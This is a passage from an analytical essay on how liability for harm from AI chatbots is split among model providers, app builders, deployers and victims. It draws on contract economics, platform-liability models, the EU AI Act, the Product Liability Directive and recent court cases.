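Economists associate this reasoning with Ronald Coase. If it is right, whom the public blames determines which company pays for safety, but not how many accidents happen. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* relies on similar reasoning when it leaves the split between developer and deployer to their contract.

The provider can avoid paying for the check by making it a condition of access, and can raise its price to cover the blame it still expects. Apple, itself under pressure, did something similar when it held back Grok's update until xAI had made more changes.

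However, a contract can only move blame between the companies that sign it. If the blame falls on the pharmacy's customers, both precautions together would save them 30 and cost 10, so in theory they should pay for them. But there are thousands of customers, each facing a tiny risk. Hardly any know that the provider exists, and none will organise the others. If the blame falls on the software, it cannot pay anyone. Blame that falls on users is therefore more harmful than blame that falls on the wrong company.

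### What the providers' terms say

Model providers' standard contracts put most of the responsibility for how people use a model on the business customer. OpenAI (2025) made customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including what people do through their apps. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require each side to obey the laws that apply to its own part, and require the customer and its users to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

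Indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's losses, move some cost the other way. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, promise to protect API customers if a third party claims that the model's output infringes the claimant's intellectual property. One of the exceptions depends on what the customer knew or should have known. Anthropic makes a similar promise, but according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, the version it introduced in January 2024 did not cover customers' modifications or combinations of its model with other people's technology or content, and nearly every app builder makes one or the other.

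The objection is strongest for copyright. The provider chose the training data and the start-up had no way to inspect it, so the indemnity puts the cost on the company that could have prevented the problem. By the same reasoning, the provider should share the cost of bad medical advice, at least in the model, where its precaution is the more effective one. But a copyright indemnity doesn't cover a customer who bled after taking ibuprofen. Providers probably indemnify copyright claims and not medical ones because of what customers asked for. Companies were openly afraid of copyright lawsuits when they first bought these products, and an indemnity helped to sell them.

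### When a contract can't do the job

Four problems can stop the companies from reaching a good agreement, and they tend to come together.

Most small customers accept the provider's standard terms without negotiating. Our start-up might be willing to pay 20 for better training, but the provider will not retrain a model for one small customer. Thirty such start-ups could together offer 600 if they knew of each other and could agree on what to ask for.

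It also costs money to make and enforce an agreement. The start-up's check saves 10 and costs 5, so the two companies have a gain of 5 to share. If the provider has to spend 6 on drafting terms and inspecting the app, the agreement is not worth making. A large bank's chatbot might justify the expense, but a provider with thousands of small customers will rely on a usage policy without inspecting each app.

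Insolvency is more serious, because it undermines agreements that look sound. A start-up may promise to cover all the losses from its app, but if it has only 20 in the bank, it can lose at most 20 in an incident. Its safety check then saves it only 2 on average, so it does not spend the 5 that the check costs. The check would be worth buying only if the start-up had more than 50.

Hua and Spier's model is mainly about when to hold a platform liable for harm caused by the firms that use it. If firms can pay in full for the harm they cause, the harmful ones stay away and the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can't pay in full, making the platform liable gives it a reason to keep them out, either by raising its price or by finding and blocking them. Which of these works depends on how much the firms can pay. Suppose a harmful firm earns 12 each time it reaches a user and injures 40%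 of users, while a safe firm earns 10 and injures 10%.

- If a firm can pay only 5 per injury, the harmful firm keeps 10 on average and the safe one 9.50. Any price that drives away the harmful firms drives away the safe ones first, so the platform has to look for them.
- If a firm can pay 10 per injury, the harmful firm keeps 8 and the safe one 9. A price of 8.50 gets rid of the harmful firms without any searching.

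A model provider that sells access to thousands of small app builders is in a similar position to this platform, which is a reason to put some blame on the provider even when a builder made the mistake. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) offers less support for this. In its model, a platform that is free to choose accepts no liability, because sharing it would make sellers spend less on safety, and forcing the platform to accept some can help or hurt consumers.

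Hua and Spier's model and Zennyo's differ largely in where the harm comes from. In Hua and Spier's, some firms are harmful from the start, so the platform's task is to find them. In Zennyo's, sellers decide how much care to take, and they take less when someone else shares the liability. App builders probably include both kinds. In slides for an earlier version of their paper, Hua and Spier (2023) listed indemnities and side contracts as future work, so their model does not settle whether private agreements could replace platform liability.

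Finally, the provider often can't see whether the start-up has taken the precaution. Facebook, for example, accepted certificates that Cambridge Analytica's data had been deleted and did not check them. A provider can demand information. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests about how they use the service. But a customer could answer those requests without having built the safeguard.

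The provider could instead pay the start-up a bonus for each year without an incident. Once the provider has taken its own precaution, the start-up's check raises the chance of such a year from 80% to 90%. The bonus would have to be more than 50 to justify the 5 that the check costs the start-up, so the provider would expect to pay about 45 to avoid 10 of harm. A penalty of just over 50 after an incident would work equally well and cost the provider far less, but only if the start-up had 50 to pay. Hidden precautions are therefore a manageable problem when the customer can afford the penalty, but a very difficult one otherwise.

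### A rule for one company can backfire

Regulators can step in where contracts fail, but a badly aimed rule can have the same effect as badly aimed blame. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that builds a general AI system and an app builder that adapts it. In the simplest version, each company chooses how much safety to add. Customers pay more for a safer product, the two companies share the revenue, and each further improvement costs more than the one before. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

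With the numbers the paper uses in its proofs, and with the revenue split equally, the results are:

| Rule | Safety the provider adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Builder must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and builder 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule in the second row requires slightly less safety than the companies would have reached without it. Because the rule guarantees that the builder will do the work, the provider stops spending on safety and its profit rises by about 30%. The builder does everything and barely breaks even, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule.

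Public blame that falls only on app builders could have a similar effect if it forces them to bring their products up to a passable standard. The provider would then cut its existing safety spending, because it knows that somebody downstream has to make up the difference, whereas in the pharmacy model a provider that escapes blame only fails to add a precaution.

In the third row, both companies earn more when both do more on safety, but the builder could break an agreement to do so because it moves last. Once the provider has raised safety to 0.5, the builder can add 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it promised, and earn about 0.31 instead of 0.25. The provider would then be worse off than with no agreement. A rule that binds both companies makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

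In a mathematical model where a provider and a builder share revenue and costs rise in a particular way, there is always some weak rule for the builder alone that backfires. This is true however unequally they split the revenue, but a wider range of rules backfires when the provider takes more of it. In a simulation with three builders, a rule for the builders alone made two of the three products less safe.

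These results are about a model, though, not real companies, and the model leaves out injured customers, lawsuits and bad publicity. It also assumes that customers pay for safety they can recognise, which is doubtful for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Only weak rules can backfire. A minimum safety level at or above what the companies would have reached on their own can't make the product less safe, as long as both stay in business. To set such a minimum, a regulator would have to know how safe the product would have been without it.

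## Laws that divide responsibility along the chain

Lawmakers can set minimum safety standards, and they can also decide before an accident which company will be responsible for it. Such a rule can correct public blame, for instance by making a supplier pay even though no newspaper has named it. It can also follow public blame, if lawmakers write it after a scandal or hold liable whichever company has its name on the product. Recent European and American laws do some of each.

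### The EU's providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act puts different duties on "providers" and "deployers". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. In the pharmacy example, the AI company is the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the chatbot, and the pharmacy is the deployer. The customer is neither a provider nor a deployer.

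The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education and policing, or those inside regulated products like medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments up to July 2026, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
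2. It substantially modifies such a system.
3. It changes the purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that starts ranking job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot would become a provider in the third way. Putting its logo on the chatbot would make the pharmacy a provider only if the chatbot were high-risk, which probably depends on whether it counts as a medical device. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that a company that modifies the underlying model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The start-up's written instructions would hardly change the model that much.

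The second and third triggers match responsibility to control fairly well, since a chatbot's maker can't test for a use that only the employer knows about. The first assigns responsibility by brand name. A company that merely rebrands a system may know very little about it, but customers see its name and will blame it.

When a new company takes over as provider of a system, the original provider loses that role for that system but must hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. This addresses a problem that Reed and colleagues described, in which the business at the end of the chain never hears of weaknesses that others found upstream. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its standard terms might be enough to rule this out.

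Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must also agree in writing on what information and assistance they will give its provider. Free open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office may publish template contract terms, which could help small companies that lack the power to negotiate their own.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added fines for breaking these duties to help and to agree terms. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026.

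| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) attributes the delay to the need for technical standards, many of which are unfinished. Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Article 25 is one of the postponed rules, so it does not yet give anyone a reason to disclose information.

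The ban on sexual images came after the public blame over the Grok scandal, but its drafters still divided responsibility by control. Providers must build in reasonable safeguards, while deployers break the rule only if they use a system in order to make such images. This is close to Malle and colleagues' path model of blame. Most of the people who typed the requests to Grok were presumably not "deployers", because their use was personal, so punishing them is still left to criminal law.

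### Strict liability for software

The AI Act works through regulators and fines, so people who want compensation will usually need another law. The European Union's new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one. The EU corrected it in May.

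Liability under the directive is strict. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to prove that anybody was careless. Software now expressly counts as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the woman on warfarin lived in an EU country, she could claim against several parties:

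- **The start-up**, as the manufacturer.
- **The pharmacy**, if its logo on the screen presents it as the manufacturer.
- **The AI company**, if its model was a defective component that made the chatbot defective.
- **An importer or EU representative**, if the manufacturer or the component maker is outside the EU.
- **A distributor**, if she can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking. Under certain conditions this also applies to online platforms, which could include the app store.

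She could demand the whole sum from any company that is liable, and no contract could limit her claim.

The AI company has a defence that the start-up lacks. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. This defence might well succeed if the start-up had told the model to answer every question confidently and never mention a pharmacist. The start-up is responsible for the components it chose to build in as well as for its own work. It can try to recover money from the AI company afterwards, but the directive leaves most of the details to national law.

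A patient would find it hard to prove a defect inside a large model, so the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that a defect is likely.

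Companies can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That will be a weak defence for invented or mistaken answers, which have been a well-known fault of chatbots for years. An injured person's fault can reduce their compensation, but a third party's fault cannot. Under this directive, the victim's compensation would therefore fall if jurors shifted blame from the AI to the victim, but not if they shifted it to another user.

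The directive covers only some kinds of harm and compensates only individuals, so few of those affected in the earlier cases could have used it, even if the products had been new. It covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, which means the families suing over chatbots might have had a claim, and perhaps some of the women in Grok's images. Jake Moffatt would not have had one because he lost only money, and neither would the rental firms that lost bookings, because they were businesses.

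National governments also have to write the directive into their own laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's report from late summer, found that only three of the 27 member states had finished and that five had made no visible progress. The Bundestag, the German parliament, passed its version in October, according to the governing parties' announcement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It covers apps and AI systems and lets consumers claim for lost data, Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. In the United States, no state has adopted strict liability specifically for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*.

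### When one company can't pay

Two main rules govern what each company owes when several are at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them, and that company can then try to recover the others' shares. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share.

Suppose a court finds that the pharmacy customer lost £100,000 and puts 10% of the fault on her, 60% on the start-up and 30% on the AI company. The start-up is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

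| Rule | The AI company pays | The customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | £30,000 | £70,000 |
| Joint and several, but only for a company with at least 51% of the fault | £30,000 | £70,000 |
| Others absorb the bankrupt company's share in proportion to their own fault | £75,000 | £25,000 |
| Joint and several liability | £90,000 | £10,000 |

If the start-up could pay, the customer would collect £90,000 under all four rules. The rules differ only in who carries the risk that a company is bankrupt or missing. The rule in the second row doesn't help her here because the only company above the threshold is the start-up, which has no money.

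According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier AI Act covers discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. In these claims, courts decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. This roughly matches the views of Lima and colleagues' participants, who gave the hiring firm and the developer nearly equal duties in the case of a rejected job applicant. It also helps correct the public's tendency to blame only the company that made the decision. But if each company owes only its own share, an applicant who wins against a bankrupt developer loses the developer's share.

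Another court let claims against a software supplier proceed without a special law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court's theory was that the software had acted as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday could be directly liable.

According to PYMNTS, a California law, AB 316, has prevented companies since 1 January 2026 from blaming the AI itself in court (the "rogue agent" defence), whether they built the system, changed it or only used it. The law doesn't settle who takes the AI's share of the blame. When the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* had to stop blaming the AI, they often moved some of its share to the user or the victim.

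The paper on that experiment suggests making companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI jointly and severally liable. This would help when blame leaks to a user with no money, because the victim could still collect that user's share from the deployer. It would not help when blame leaks to the victim, whose compensation shrinks with or without joint liability. By the strict measure, blame leaked to the victim in more than half of the answers that leaked any.

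### Google's search summaries

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above its search results. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check the answers themselves and that they know not to trust AI blindly.

The court's reasoning depended on whose words they were. Ordinary search results point to pages that other people wrote, but a summary is a new text, which the court regarded as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Once the statement is Google's own, it makes little difference that a reader could have looked elsewhere.

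The defence is weaker still when the injured person isn't the reader. Schneier mentions Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Checking the facts himself wouldn't stop strangers from believing the summary. But the pharmacy's customer read the answer herself, so under the Product Liability Directive, a court might reduce her compensation if she had ignored a clear warning to ask a pharmacist.

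Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds. Tests earlier in 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of summaries, which he calculates is 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but the true number must still be very large. He would welcome a ruling that forced Google to make such errors very rare.

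The court and the public would probably have blamed the same company, because Google trains the model, builds the search engine and shows the answer. The ruling therefore doesn't show how German courts would divide liability among separate companies. The case resembles Moffatt's against Air Canada, in which the airline also argued that the customer should have checked the answer.

### One visible company, or a share for each?

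Lawmakers can make one visible company pay the victim and leave it to recover the money from its suppliers, or they can make each company pay according to what it controlled.

The best argument for holding a single visible company liable is that it helps victims. The woman in hospital knows the pharmacy's name but not the start-up's or the AI company's, and she can't afford experts to work out which of them caused the error. The visible company also chose its suppliers and can insure itself. In a 1944 case over an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread the cost among its customers. Schneier adds that excusing companies for an AI's mistakes would reward them for replacing people. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's view that whoever instructs a tool should be responsible for it leads to a similar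 result, at least when the deployer gives the instructions.

The argument for dividing liability is that having to pay for an accident makes a company more careful only if the company could have done something to prevent it. Reed and colleagues argue that putting all the liability on one party makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Joint and several liability can make this worse, because a company with 1% of the fault may have to pay nearly the whole award if the others at fault have no money. Large suppliers might then stop serving small customers, as they might when the press blames them for everything.

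Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes dividing responsibility by treating an AI system as a series of human decisions about what to optimise, how to train the model, where to deploy it, what to ask it, and whether to act when it goes wrong. He argues that each party should answer for its own decisions, and bear more responsibility the more specific its intentions were and the more foreseeable the harm. In one of his examples, a user mentions a school shooting to a chatbot that can search the web, then asks it for a map of a particular school. Hilbert would shift responsibility away from the model's developer and towards the company that designed the chat interface if that company had cut the memory between messages, so that nothing connected the two requests.

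This is persuasive for a case with one obvious design choice. But in the pharmacy, the wrong answer came from the model's training, the start-up's instructions and the lack of a check by a pharmacist. Hilbert accepts joint and several liability where nobody can separate the contributions, which may often be the case with AI. His approach would then give similar results to the one it competes with.

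If a company can't be found, holding an available one liable is better for the victim, because somebody still has to pay. When liability is strictly divided, though, every company in court gains by blaming one that isn't there. The directive's one-month deadline gives distributors a reason to keep records of their suppliers. Hilbert suggests borrowing from the US Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste, which makes polluters prove that they contributed less, instead of making others prove how much each polluter contributed.

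He also mentions shared funds, such as the American scheme that taxes each dose of vaccine to compensate people who may have been injured. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund could pay someone harmed by an app whose maker is anonymous. But if careful and careless companies paid the same tax, it would give neither a reason to spend more on safety. The directive also lets member states pay victims from compensation schemes when everyone liable is insolvent.

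The two approaches are compatible if the victim collects first and the companies argue about control afterwards, which is roughly what the directive provides for. The remaining dispute is over who should cover a bankrupt company's share. It seems fairer to put that on the other companies than on the victim, because they chose to do business with the bankrupt company and she often didn't know it existed.

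The weak point is recovering the money, because the pharmacy or the start-up may have accepted terms years ago that leave it with the whole bill, even for mistakes that only the AI company could have prevented. In the precaution model, the AI company would then have no reason to improve its training. A law that guarantees the victim's compensation therefore improves safety upstream only if it also protects the smaller companies' right to recover the money. Even then, the companies will usually settle who pays in private, long after newspapers have blamed the pharmacy.
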